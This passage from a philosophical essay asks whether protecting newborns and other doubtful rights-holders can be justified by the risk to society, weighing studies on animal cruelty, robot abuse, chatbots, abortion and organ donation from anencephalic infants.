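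Researchers cannot ethically have children harm animals, but they can test whether teaching kindness to animals changes how children relate to people. In 1992, Frank Ascione reported an experiment in which he randomly chose some primary-school classes to receive about 40 hours of lessons over a year on treating animals humanely. The effects carried over to the children's empathy with people, most clearly among fourth-graders. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than any comparison of criminal records. However, Ascione measured empathy with questionnaires, and lessons about caring for animals may teach children about caring in general. The experiment also does not show that children without such lessons would grow up dangerous.

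### Slaughterhouses and the human–animal divide

Kant's remark about butchers has a modern counterpart in research on slaughterhouse towns. Crime often rises in American towns where a large slaughterhouse opens, and observers have usually blamed the arrival of many young men, poverty or unemployment. In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates* (2009), Amy Fitzgerald, Linda Kalof and Thomas Dietz asked whether the work itself might contribute. They studied 581 counties outside metropolitan areas from 1994 to 2002, controlled for such differences in population and employment, and compared slaughterhouses with industries such as steel forging, where the work is also hard and dangerous but involves no killing.

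Counties with more slaughterhouse workers had more arrests in total, and more for violent crimes, rape and other sex offences. The other industries studied had no comparable effect. The researchers estimated that an average slaughterhouse with 175 workers would add about two arrests a year.

In one respect, this study is closer to the vaccine trial than the research on animal abusers is. Slaughterhouse workers kill lawfully, as a job, and most of them presumably did not choose it because they are cruel. But the study uses figures for whole counties, so we cannot tell whether the people arrested worked in the slaughterhouses or had even met anyone who did. Exhausting shifts and high staff turnover could also disrupt a town, and the comparison with other industries does not fully account for this. The study makes a hardening effect more plausible but does not show that one exists.

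The way people think about animals might affect how they treat one another, even if they never hurt an animal. Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson studied this in Canadian students in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (2010). Students who thought humans and animals were more alike tended to see immigrants as more fully human and to view them more favourably. In an experiment, reading that animals are like humans made students see immigrants as more human, but reading that humans are like animals did not.

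These results are awkward for Carruthers, who wanted to protect all humans by relying on a sharp boundary between them and other animals. If Costello and Hodson are right, stressing that boundary may encourage people to place unpopular humans on the animals' side of it. But the students reported their attitudes shortly after reading a text, and a small change in what someone says about immigrants may not affect how she treats them. A rule can also give every human rights without anyone stressing that animals are inferior.

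### Darling's case for protecting robots

If hurting animals does harden people, this may be because they know that the animals suffer. Researchers can use robots to test whether the appearance of suffering is enough. In an overview of how moral attitudes toward one kind of being spill over to another, Manoli and Pauketat mention research in which children's concern for a living dog extended to a robot dog. Kant's argument would apply to robots only if the effect ran the other way, from machines to living beings.

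*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) considers giving limited legal protection, modeled on animal abuse laws, to robots designed to interact with people as companions or helpers. One such robot is PARO, a mechanical baby seal that keeps people with dementia company. In a workshop, Darling handed out small robotic dinosaurs and told participants to hit or damage them. The participants were clearly uncomfortable, although they knew the dinosaurs felt nothing.

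She uses this kind of reaction in two arguments. In one, which Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes, she assumes that society wants to protect animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' own capacities. If so, it might protect robots for the same reason. This argument is related to the argument from offence, and it gives no reason to protect a robot that nobody is attached to.

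Her other argument, which applies Kant's reasoning about animals to robots, is that people who get used to hurting lifelike machines may become more willing to hurt living beings. David Levy adds that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to believe that this is an acceptable way to treat humans. Flattery lists more than a dozen other authors who have defended some version of this reasoning.

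### Whether people can keep the two apart

Sweeney replies that people who hit a robot believe it feels nothing, whereas people who hurt an animal believe it is in pain. Children often see their parents lose their temper with a laptop, and nobody expects this to teach the children that they may hit a sister. She compares a social robot to a character in a film. We may weep when the character dies but laugh about it a few minutes after leaving the cinema, because we knew all along that nobody had been hurt.

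As evidence that children separate the two, she cites a 2021 study by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues, in which children practised ways of speaking with an artificial agent but did not seem to carry them over into their general conversations with people. The study is relevant, but the children had learned a harmless verbal trick, and a habit of ignoring cries of pain might be more or less likely to spread.

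Sweeney puts more weight on violent video games, whose players also inflict great apparent suffering on victims they know are fictional. Politicians and newspapers blamed such games for American school shootings in the 1990s. She objects that they mistook correlation for causation, and adds that "if anything" the opposite is true, because adolescents who play computer games tend to have better mental health and closer families. But this is also a correlation, and happy children may have more time and money for games.

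Better evidence has appeared since the shootings. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Those who played violent games more often became slightly more physically aggressive over time, even after the researchers accounted for initial aggression. After adjusting for other known differences, they found a standardised effect of about 0.08, so they would expect a player whose exposure to violent games was one standard deviation above another's to be less than a tenth of a standard deviation more aggressive later.

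In an experiment published in 2019, Simone Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, to play a non-violent game, or to play nothing. They found no significant increase in aggression among those who played the violent game. But the experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the combined studies.

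People therefore seem to be good at separating fictional victims from real ones, though perhaps not perfectly. Sweeney argues that they would do so even with a robot designed for practising self-defence, because a student who had learned to throw it would notice a living opponent's warm skin and sweat and know that this opponent could be hurt. She claims that someone who enjoys destroying robots is "no more emotionally prepared" to harm a living thing than anyone else. She may be right, but she offers no direct evidence.

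According to the MIT Alumni Association, Darling has reported that people with low empathic concern for others treat a robot differently from people with high empathic concern. She suggests using robots to measure empathy. The way someone treats a robot might reveal their disposition toward people without changing it.

### The reply from human welfare

Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that the whole debate about robot rights is misguided. They see a robot as a tool that people use within their own lives and practices, so it makes no more sense to deny it rights than to grant them. They are concerned with the harm that machines already do to people. Their examples include biased software that predicts who will commit crimes, vacuum cleaners that map people's homes, and the badly paid work of labelling images to train AI systems. They also describe Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair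 user who was trapped in the road because a delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. They say that asking whether a ban on such robots would infringe the robots' rights is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to protect robots for their own sake. It is less effective against Darling's Kantian argument, which also starts from human welfare. Birhane and van Dijk even allow for that argument when they discuss Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Milgram's volunteers believed they were giving a man painful electric shocks, though he was an actor and felt none. Some were badly shaken by what they thought they had done. Birhane and van Dijk conclude that someone who treats a robot as a slave does it no injustice, but may become a slave owner in her own eyes. They grant that if this became common, society might have reasons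 to reject the practice.

The disagreement is then mostly about how large the danger is and what harm trying to prevent it might do. Sweeney fears that legal protection would hold back the development of robots that help people with dementia. Birhane and van Dijk fear that the debate itself diverts attention from people whom machines already harm. Preventing an effect that nobody has yet observed would not justify either harm.

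Flattery defends the Kantian argument against several objections, but he also concludes that if lifelike robots are dangerous because people might practise cruelty on them, those who accept the argument have some reason not to build them. This might be much easier than passing laws to protect the robots, though no similar solution is available for newborns.

### What onlookers feel

Recent experiments have measured how people react to seeing someone abuse a robot. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a man broke the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people kicked or shoved a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid one. Viewers' average reported anger was 4.19 for the two-legged robot, 4.12 for the humanoid and 3.04 for the spider. The type of robot accounted for roughly 8% of the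 variation in anger and 3% of the variation in guilt. Software that analysed viewers' faces detected the most anger at the abuse of the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the eeriest.

The type of abuse varied with the type of robot, so people may have been reacting partly to the kicking and laughter. It is also unclear whether the humanoid robot made viewers feel guiltier than the spider did, because that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

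*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of participants, average age and average anger as the first paper. It apparently analyses the same group again, this time looking at moral values, so it does not independently confirm the first paper. Among the 68 people with more traditional values who saw the two-legged or humanoid robot, about 40% favoured some legal protection for robots. Many condemned the abusers' character, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

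Neither paper can answer that question, because the researchers recorded how onlookers felt and what they thought about the abuse, but did not measure how anyone treated other people afterwards. None of the participants abused a robot themselves. Many people already believe that the two kinds of bullying are linked, which may help explain why Darling's proposal appeals to them, but their belief isn't evidence that the link exists. If anything, the viewers' anger suggests that watching one such video had not made them indifferent. To test Kant's claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to hurt robots repeatedly or to treat them well, then measure whether the first group became less helpful or more aggressive towards humans than the second.

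### Chatbots that seem conscious

Sweeney's reply to Darling depends on people believing that robots cannot feel pain, and she says the case would need reassessing if they came to think otherwise. Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), argue that some users already regard AI systems as conscious, and that this matters more than whether the systems really are. In their view, when an AI system seems conscious like a human, dealing with it activates the same mental patterns as dealing with a person, so the way someone treats the system may carry over into how they treat people.

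The paper's claim explains why laptops and chatbots might affect people differently. Nobody thinks a frozen laptop is upset, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may half believe she has hurt its feelings. However, the paper only argues that carry-over exists and does not demonstrate it experimentally.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that talking to it had affected their dealings with family and friends more. This fits the theory, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to see the chatbot as humanlike. Those who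 did also tended to have a stronger desire for company, which might explain why they reported more effects. The participants had ordinary conversations with the chatbot, so the experiment did not test how being cruel to one affects people.

If carry-over depends on seeing the victim as someone who feels, it should be much stronger for newborns than for robots. Almost everyone who holds a crying newborn believes that she is in distress, and the researchers in the vaccine trial would have to learn to disregard that belief every day. But a surgeon who removed the heart of a permanently unconscious patient would believe that the patient felt nothing, so he might keep his sympathy for other people, as surgeons do when they cut into patients under anaesthetic.

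## How far does the argument reach, and who pays for the protection?

If protecting newborns teaches people to respect everyone's rights, protecting fetuses and embryos might teach them to respect those rights even more, since the claim that exclusion spreads from one group to another is not specific to newborns. The burdens of protection, which often fall on particular people, limit the argument. A ban on killing newborns with no relatives mostly costs taxpayers some money. A ban on abortion burdens pregnant women, and a ban on taking organs from infants born without most of their brain burdens sick children who need those organs.

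### Abortion and the "culture of life"

Regan's appeal to the moral climate covered human beings who are soon to be born, and Dorf asks how soon he meant. Dorf draws the line at sentience, but Regan's reasoning does not support that limit, because a practice can change how people regard individuals whether or not its victims feel anything. An opponent of abortion could argue that a society that lets people end human life at any stage teaches them to see some human lives as disposable. This argument would cover a one-day-old embryo. Dorf calls it a "culture-of-life" argument and thinks one could easily find support for it in Regan.

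Carruthers's slippery slope argument seems to apply to fetuses too, since he admits that they shade into babies just as babies shade into adults. If most people would forget why a rule excludes babies, they might also forget why it excludes fetuses.

He answers in *Contractualism and Animals* that the contractors should consider how people respond before they have any moral beliefs. The suffering of a baby or a senile person naturally moves us, but we respond less naturally to a fetus, especially in the early stages, unless we already believe it has some moral status. He concludes that a rule denying rights to fetuses, and so allowing at least early abortions, would be quite easy to defend against abuse.

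This reply is plausible for early pregnancy, and it is similar to English's view that a fetus should get more protection as it comes to look like a baby. But it makes the safety of a line depend on people's feelings rather than on how sharp the line is, and feelings can change. Expectant parents now routinely see a fetus move on ultrasound months before birth, which may well affect them whatever they believe about its status. The reply also does little to justify abortion at eight months, when a fetus looks much like a newborn.

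The culture-of-life argument has its own weakness, since many countries have permitted abortion for decades without becoming visibly more dangerous for adults. Japan has done so since the late 1940s and has one of the world's lowest murder rates. This doesn't prove that abortion has no effect on the moral climate, but anyone who would forbid abortion to protect other people needs some evidence that it endangers them.

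### What protecting fetuses costs women

Warren (1989), in *The Moral Significance of Birth*, argues that the law should recognise a new person at birth and not before. Part of her case for protecting everyone after birth is an argument from societal risk. Powerful groups have long justified oppression by claiming that their victims were mentally inferior. If equal rights depended on a capacity for thought or self-awareness, those in power would apply the test with bias. She therefore suggests that the only workable test for human beings who have already been born may be whether they are sentient or could become sentient again. She acknowledges that consistency may seem to require the same rights for sentient fetuses.

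She rejects that conclusion because nobody can give a fetus medical care, or any other benefit, without doing something to the woman who carries it. Her most disturbing example is Angie Carder, a cancer patient in Washington who was not expected to live much longer. In June 1987 the hospital's administrators obtained a court order for a Caesarean section, although Carder, her family and her doctors all opposed it. The doctors thought that the fetus was too undeveloped to live and that Carder would probably not survive the operation. Both died soon afterwards. An appeals court overturned the order in 1990.

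Warren expected that equal rights for fetuses would lead to more cases like one in San Diego, where prosecutors charged a woman with felony child neglect after her son was born with brain damage and died. They alleged that she had ignored her doctor's advice about sex and drugs and had delayed going to hospital when she began to bleed. The charges were dismissed, but only because the law had not been meant for such cases. A bill in New South Wales would have made women liable for smoking or eating unhealthy food during pregnancy. Warren added that fear of prosecution might keep poor women away from doctors, which would harm the fetuses the law was supposed to protect.

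This objection is more damaging than an appeal to expense. Under the argument from societal risk, protection is meant to make violations of undisputed rights rarer, and women's rights are undisputed. A policy that leads to forced surgery violates those rights directly and with certainty, in return for an uncertain reduction in violations elsewhere. Warren concludes that the law cannot treat a pregnant woman and her fetus as equals without taking basic rights away from the woman.

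Her objection to equal rights for fetuses is compatible with giving them weaker protection. She wants the law to punish other people whose malice or negligence injures a pregnant woman or her fetus. Such laws restrict attackers and careless drivers, not the woman, so someone who worries about the moral climate can support them with little loss to anyone's rights.

Warren's view of infanticide also takes into account the burden of protection on others. In a rich country, people are usually willing to adopt an infant whose parents cannot raise her, so a ban need not place an intolerable burden on anyone. But Warren deliberately leaves open the possibility that killing a newborn is the least tragic choice where there is severe poverty, or where women face savage punishment for giving birth outside marriage.

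She questions the claim that tolerating infanticide erodes other moral norms, and she does not rest her case on it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead reported that among the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea, a father waited to hear the sex of his newborn and then told the midwives whether to wash the baby. They left unwashed babies to die. Yet Mead portrayed the Arapesh as gentle people who were very kind to their children.

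Warren's article nevertheless suggests one way infanticide may have harmed adults. In almost every society that tolerated it, most of the victims were girls, and she thinks that killing them probably reinforced women's low standing. The influence surely ran the other way too, since parents killed daughters because their society already valued women less. But if she is right, failing to protect newborn girls did some harm to women, whose rights are not in doubt.

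### Whether a line at birth can be consistent

A fetus can now survive outside the womb from a little under 22 weeks, and some pregnancies last more than nine months. For about four months, then, the same human being could be either a fetus or a premature infant. McMahan (2013), in *Infanticide and moral consistency*, argues that if moral status depends only on what a being is like in itself, it cannot depend on whether the being is inside or outside the womb. His example is a 2003 American law against "partial-birth" abortion. In a breech delivery, whether the doctor commits a crime can depend on whether the fetus's navel has emerged.

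Many people answer that a woman may refuse to let a fetus use her body, whatever its moral status. McMahan replies that this right usually entitles her to have the fetus removed, and that once it can survive outside her, doctors can normally remove it alive. Her right justifies killing it only if a live delivery would be too great a burden on her.

Someone who draws the line at birth because of societal risk can accept nearly all of this. On that view, birth matters even if it does not change the child's moral status. Everyone can recognise it, and it changes who has to bear the burden of keeping the child alive, since anyone can feed a newborn. McMahan himself says that infanticide is generally worse than late abortion partly because governments can spread the burden of caring for an infant. His argument is a stronger objection to the view that newborns have the same moral status as adults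 but viable fetuses do not.

A line that depends on how much protection burdens others can move when that burden changes. If a live delivery would be no harder on a woman than an abortion, sparing a viable fetus burdens her less, and the case for treating it differently from a premature infant becomes weaker. Artificial wombs could extend this to much earlier fetuses. Warren thought that keeping huge numbers of them alive would probably be ruinously expensive and might not be good for parents or children. These are serious problems, but of a different kind from forced surgery, and a society with artificial wombs could not dismiss the claims of early fetuses by saying that protecting them must violate women's rights.

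McMahan also doubts that people treat newborns as equals even now. A hospital once consulted him about a fetus with Down's syndrome and a heart defect that would be fatal within a year without surgery. As he recalls, the surgery had about a 70% chance of success. The parents opposed abortion but wanted to refuse the surgery, and everyone else on the ethics committee thought this acceptable. McMahan pointed out that nobody would have accepted refusing surgery for a child without Down's syndrome, or for one whose heart defect was discovered at age one or two.

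He takes this as evidence that most people believe newborns have a lower status than older children. It could also mean that people can give newborns less protection without becoming careless about everyone else. But most children with Down's syndrome grow up to have friends, plans and opinions. A committee that would let such a child die, but would save a child without Down's syndrome who had the same heart condition, may already be excluding people in the way Carruthers feared.

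### Organs from infants who will never be conscious

Anencephaly is a birth defect in which most of the brain, skull and scalp never form. A baby with the condition may have a working brainstem, which controls breathing and reflexes, so she can suck, cry and make the facial expressions of a healthy newborn. But she lacks the parts of the brain that doctors believe are necessary for consciousness. Most such infants die within days. *Anencephalic Newborns as Organ Donors* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, includes a 1994 report by the association's ethics council, which concluded that these infants "cannot have interests of any kind".

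If the council was right, most other reasons for protecting such an infant disappear. She cannot suffer, and she will never become a person whose plans an early injury could disrupt. Her parents may themselves want surgeons to use her organs, so that some good can come of her short life. A prohibition on killing her would then have to rest largely on its effects on other people.

In the early 1990s, between 30% and 50% of American children under two who needed a transplant died waiting for one. Anencephalic infants could have supplied some of the organs, but the "dead donor rule" forbids surgeons to remove vital organs from anyone still alive. By the time an anencephalic infant's brainstem has stopped working, her organs are usually too damaged to use.

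In December 1987, Loma Linda University Medical Center in California tried to solve this problem without breaking the rule. Its doctors put anencephalic newborns on respirators and waited for their brainstems to fail. Critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987) objected to prolonging a life solely to obtain organs, and feared that surgeons might operate on a living patient. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Harvesting of Baby Organs Not Feasible*, all 13 attempts failed. Full intensive care kept the brainstem alive along with the organs, while delaying care risked depriving the organs of oxygen. The hospital suspended the programme after nine months, having spent about $250,000. Joyce Peabody, who headed its neonatology division, said the staff had found it difficult to watch the babies die.

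While the programme ran, some doctors referred infants who were not anencephalic. The AMA council reports this but does not say whether the doctors had made mistakes or hoped to widen the programme. Either possibility gives the argument some support, because doctors who were supposed to identify a narrow group with an unmistakable condition began to include others within months. However, the others were also newborns, presumably with severe impairments, so the referrals don't show any danger to adults. And since Loma Linda took organs only from infants who had died, nobody had said that anencephalic infants lacked a right to life. The demand for organs may have been enough to lead doctors beyond the programme's limits.

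### The Florida case and the doctors' reversal

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992) concerned a girl whose parents learned in about the eighth month of pregnancy that she had anencephaly. Her mother agreed to a Caesarean section, hoping it would keep the baby's organs healthy enough to transplant into other children. After the birth, the parents asked the hospital to declare the baby legally dead so surgeons could take the organs at once. The doctors refused for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit. The baby died within days, while the case was still in the courts.

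The judges held that she had been alive, because her heart was beating and she was breathing. They would have changed the legal definition of death only if public necessity or fundamental rights required it, and they found no consensus that either did. Doctors had reported only 12 successful transplants from anencephalic infants by 1990, and prenatal screening was already reducing the number of such births. Some physicians warned that "the slippery slope is real", because others had proposed using infants with less severe defects. The judges noted this warning but declined to say who was right.

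The opinion also gives evidence of how well people keep to such a boundary. Anencephaly has four precise diagnostic criteria, yet the judges complained that some people who submitted arguments had applied the word to children several years old with abnormal but intact skulls. These people may have wanted to protect such children by showing that they could live for years. But if the law had let surgeons take organs from "anencephalic" infants, the same loose use of the word could have endangered those children.

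The American Medical Association had taken the same position as the court since 1988. In June 1994 its ethics council changed its mind and approved taking organs from anencephalic infants before death. Two specialists from outside the transplant team had to confirm the diagnosis, and the parents had to raise the subject themselves. The council recognised that state laws would also have to change.

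The council answered the objection from societal risk in its report. It argued that any new policy could start a slippery slope, so critics had to show that the danger was serious in this case. The council thought it was not, because anencephalic infants are the only human beings who have never been conscious and never will be. People with severe dementia are still conscious to some degree, and patients in a persistent vegetative state once had interests and an identity. The council also argued that the exception would not frighten potential donors, since none of them could ever become anencephalic, and Bentham had made the same point about infanticide.

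*Considering Organ Donation by Anencephalic Neonates* (Lagay, 2004) describes the reaction as immediate, widespread and highly critical. Parents, individual doctors, religious groups and medical specialty societies protested. The new opinion also conflicted with the policy of the organisation that runs the American transplant network. In December 1995 the council withdrew the opinion, citing doubts about diagnosis and about whether these infants might have some consciousness.

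Observers disagreed about the real reason. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1996) called the official explanation face-saving and said that most doctors could see how the policy endangered many other patients. McMahan blames pressure from religious organisations. The protests show that the policy offended a great many people, but not that it would have made anyone less safe. It never had the chance to, because the law still required donors to be dead.

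The AMA's current guidance again requires doctors to wait for death. Its stated reasons for caution include the accuracy of diagnosis and the possible implications for other vulnerable people who cannot make decisions for themselves, a concern the council dismissed in 1994.

West Germany provides a little evidence of what happens without the prohibition. According to McMahan, its courts held in the 1980s that anencephalic infants are never alive, so surgeons could remove their organs without legal consequences. He reports no spread of the practice to other patients, but he was not looking for it. The German approach may also have been safer than the American proposal because it kept the rule that doctors may not kill a living patient for organs, even though it relied on a biological fiction to do so.

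Arguments for an exception have spread in print. *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?* starts from proposals to take organs from permanently unconscious patients and anencephalic infants, and suggests that doctors could extend the practice to patients whose life support they are about to withdraw. Nobody disputes that some of these patients have rights. But the argument for including them is that they will soon die anyway, not that they lack moral status. If they had agreed in advance, taking their organs might violate nobody's rights.

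### Trust against organs

How much a society gives up by protecting anencephalic infants depends on how many organs they could provide. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* estimates that about 700 of these infants are born alive each year in the United States, but many would be too small or have damaged organs. Critics calculated that only about 20 children a year would survive long-term because of a new heart or liver, and another 25 would benefit from a kidney. The AMA council thought these figures much too low, and added that saving even 20 lives is never insignificant. In a study of 12 anencephalic newborns, nearly all had usable hearts and livers when admitted.

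Critics feared that an exception would make people less willing to donate their own organs. The council replied that public trust had survived a much bigger change, the decision to count people as dead when their whole brain has stopped working, which doctors had promoted partly to obtain organs. That precedent is relevant, but the public could accept it while still believing that surgeons take vital organs only from the dead, whereas the 1994 opinion openly described its donors as still alive.

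A small loss of trust would cancel the benefit. If a country has 5,000 donors a year who each provide three organs, a 1% fall in donations means 150 fewer organs, more than three times what the critics expected anencephalic infants to provide. But refusing to donate violates no one's rights, so this objection rests on the exception's effects on welfare, which are easier to measure than the danger to rights. The council had proposed a pilot programme that, if successful, could show those effects to be harmless.

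*Ethics of Procuring and Using Organs or Tissue from Infants and Newborns* describes another option that some parents have chosen since the mid-2010s. When a fetus has a fatal defect, they continue the pregnancy and donate the baby's organs after a natural death. Many of these organs go to research because they are unsuitable for transplant. This may meet the parents' wish that something good come of the child's life, but it does not provide a heart for a child who needs one.

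### Where the argument is strongest

The cases of abortion and anencephaly suggest that the argument works best when people easily confuse a doubtful group with undisputed rights-holders, and when protecting the group places little burden on those rights-holders. Neither condition holds for early fetuses, since nobody mistakes one for an adult, and protecting one can deprive a woman of control of her body. Trained doctors rarely misdiagnose anencephaly, so taking organs from anencephalic infants would pose only a small risk to others. But so few children would benefit from the organs that even a small risk might outweigh the benefit. If the organs could save thousands of children, the same reasoning would favour an exception.

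The argument supports protecting newborns less strongly than Regan and Carruthers suppose. Nobody would mistake a day-old baby for an adult. Protecting her usually demands little of others, but in the vaccine trial it could lead to many deaths.

The argument is stronger for people with dementia or severe cognitive disabilities, whom assessors can easily misjudge. It may also be strong for patients who seem permanently unconscious. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues re-examined 44 patients whom hospital staff had diagnosed as vegetative, and found signs of consciousness in 18 of them. A hospital that took hearts from vegetative patients would probably kill some people who were aware. Protecting these patients would also mean giving up hearts that could save many adults, but the people at risk from a mistake would already be patients in the hospital.

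## Does the argument give the right reason for protecting someone?

A society could legally protect every newborn solely to make its adults safer. Its laws might be exactly right, but someone who tortures an infant wrongs the infant, and it seems strange to explain this by what might later happen to adults. Philosophers who object on these grounds usually prefer a direct account, on which people owe it to the infant to protect her. But direct accounts have their own difficulties, and some give her little or no protection.

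### Five direct accounts

In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum base moral status on sentience because, they argue, only a sentient being has a point of view from which things can go better or worse. A mouse and a newborn who can feel pain both have a stake in what happens to them, whereas a car needs petrol but has no stake in getting any.

This easily explains why nobody may torture the newborn in the vaccine trial, but it is harder to explain why researchers may not kill her painlessly to develop a vaccine. A sentience theorist could give rights to every sentient being, but DeGrazia and Millum reject this. They imagine that rodents, probably carrying disease, have invaded a house where two children live. The parents have failed to remove the rodents without killing them. DeGrazia and Millum think the parents may kill the rodents, which would be impermissible if rodents had a right not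 to be sacrificed for a greater benefit. The example is not decisive, because the rodents threaten the children, while the newborn endangers nobody. Many people believe that even an innocent rights-holder loses some protection by endangering others.

Another account bases moral status on rational agency, the capacity to act for reasons one has reflected on and to govern one's conduct by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability associates it with Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who hold that autonomous beings have a dignity that makes it wrong to treat them merely as means. If only rational agents have moral status, newborns have none. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, describes asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel outside the window. They mention self-consciousness, language, planning and knowing right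 from wrong, and he cannot recall anyone answering that they are human. He agrees that our higher status comes from our higher psychological capacities, but adds that if humans without these capacities share our status, the capacities may be sufficient for it but cannot be necessary. Students who compare themselves with squirrels have no reason to think about newborns, so their answers don't settle whether newborns matter.

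The same encyclopedia entry cites Rahul Kumar for the view that the potential to develop such a capacity is enough. This would protect the newborn in the vaccine trial, since she has that potential until the researchers kill her. DeGrazia and Millum object that a seed that could become an apple tree does not already have leaves. They focus instead on what is likely to happen. Someone who injures a two-month-old fetus will probably harm a later child if the pregnant woman intends to give birth, but there will be no child to harm if she is about to have an abortion. Carruthers points out in *Contractualism and Animals* that a principle against preventing rational agents from coming into existence would have implications for contraception as well as abortion. It would also not protect senile people, who have lost their potential.

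Carl Cohen, whom Bauer and Svolba quote, includes senile people among those with rights because of the kind of being they are. Human beings characteristically make moral judgements, and Cohen says this ability is not a test to apply to individuals one by one. On his account, every member of the kind has rights, even an infant who will never be conscious. DeGrazia and Millum object that every human also belongs to other biological kinds, such as primates, mammals and vertebrates, and they think singling out the species is arbitrary.

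Bauer and Svolba consider whether misfortune could explain why species matters. A severely disabled child could have become rational if things had gone differently, whereas a mouse never could. They conclude that misfortune doesn't explain it, because the child's misfortune does not make an experiment hurt her more than it would hurt the mouse. If we feel that researchers would be exploiting her misfortune, Bauer and Svolba think this is only because we already believe she has rights.

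Vehmas and Curtis (2017), in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, argue that relationships can give someone moral status. They imagine a machine that copies a great painting atom for atom. They think the original is still more valuable because of its relation to the artist, and that everyone has reason to recognise this. Similarly, they think that being born to human parents and cared for in a human community gives people with profound disabilities a status that everyone must respect. They exclude typical anencephalic infants because, in their view, a being with no consciousness cannot receive care in the relevant sense.

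DeGrazia and Millum ask what would happen on such a view if people stopped feeling protective towards those with severe cognitive disabilities. The same question arises about newborns, because Vehmas and Curtis think someone has moral status only if the community treats them as human. Unwanted newborns might therefore lack moral status in a society that had never accepted them, which is where they would need it most. Vehmas and Curtis can appeal to Eva Kittay's idea that everyone is some mother's child, which is true even of an orphan. But if having a human mother is enough, the community's attitude no longer matters, and their account becomes much more like Cohen's.

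The table compares simple versions of these accounts with the argument from societal risk, using a hypothetical case in which someone tortures a newborn who has no relatives.

| Account | Whom does the torturer wrong? | Does she have protection if nobody else is affected? | Does it survive a change in social facts? | Do animals with similar capacities get the same protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
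| Sentience | The newborn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rational agency | Nobody, unless he harms the adult she becomes | No | She has none to lose | Yes, because they have none either |
| Potential | The newborn | Yes | Yes | No, unless they have the same potential |
| Rational kind | The newborn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bestowed status | The newborn | Yes, if the community has accepted her | Not always | No |
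| Societal risk, judged by each act | Other people, if anyone | No | No | Only if harming them is as dangerous to people |
| Societal risk, judged by general rules | Other people, or the newborn if contractualism is true | Yes, if the best rule has no exception for such cases | No | Only if leaving them unprotected is as dangerous to people |

The argument from societal risk has one advantage, included in the last column. Cohen has to explain why belonging to a species matters in itself, but a defender of this argument can justify treating newborns differently from animals with similar capacities by claiming that mistreating newborns is more dangerous to other people. That claim may be false, but it gives a reason for the difference that isn't arbitrary. The disadvantage is that newborns lose their protection if the danger disappears.

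### Astrid, her cat and her grandfather

Carruthers's astronaut Astrid uses her senile grandfather as a dartboard. She also has with her a cat and the Mona Lisa, which she legitimately owns. Suppose she throws darts at them too.

Carruthers is willing to grant that she does nothing wrong in throwing darts at the painting, since nobody else would have seen it again, though it may have been wrong to take it with her. Throwing darts at the cat is clearly wrong, and almost everyone will think throwing them at her grandfather is even worse. Nothing she does will ever upset anyone on Earth, so other people's feelings cannot explain why the cat differs from the painting. One might object that real cruelty always carries some risk of discovery. Carruthers answers that our reaction to the example is real even though the example is imaginary, and that a moral theory has to take that reaction into account.

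The direct accounts differ on what Astrid does wrong. If sentience matters, she wrongs both the cat and her grandfather. Cohen would say that only her grandfather has rights, and Vehmas and Curtis could add that he spent his life in a human community. Someone who bases moral status on rational agency would have to appeal to what her grandfather wanted when he could still reason. DeGrazia and Millum think some interests can survive in this way. If a man did not want doctors to keep him alive in an irreversible coma, he still has an interest in their respecting that wish once he is in one.

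The example refutes any attempt to explain the wrong by each act's effects on other people. Astrid cannot endanger anyone on Earth. Throwing the darts may make her crueller, but she will never meet another person, so her cruelty can harm only her grandfather and herself. If her grandfather has no moral status, the harm to him doesn't count, and it is absurd to say that she acts wrongly only because she might damage her own character.

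A justification based on the effects of a general rule is harder to refute. Suppose people are choosing between a rule that forbids everyone to torture any human being and a rule that allows an exception when nobody else will ever find out or suffer as a result. Carers alone with a senile relative might often persuade themselves that the exception applied. Some would be mistaken about whether anyone would find out, or about how senile their relative was. The rule without the exception is safer, and Astrid breaks it. Carruthers doesn't return to the grandfather after giving his own arguments for universal human rights, but those arguments imply this answer, because they concern what would happen if a whole society adopted a rule.

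A critic can propose a much narrower exception, for people who are leaving the solar system for ever and will have no further contact with Earth. Nobody caring for a relative at home could claim it. If the rule's only purpose is safety, it is hard to see why it should apply to Astrid. J. J. C. Smart made a general objection of this kind, calling it "rule worship" to follow a useful rule when breaking it would do more good.

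A defender might reply that people can learn only fairly simple rules, and that those who have learned not to torture the helpless cannot stop feeling revulsion at it when they leave Earth. This is a good reason for a society to teach the rule without exceptions. But it explains less well what Astrid does wrong, since we would condemn her just as strongly if she had easily learned the exception. The reply also fails to distinguish her grandfather from the cat, because if a rule against cruelty to animals made people safer, it would apply to her treatment of the cat for the same reason.

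### What is wrong with harming an infant

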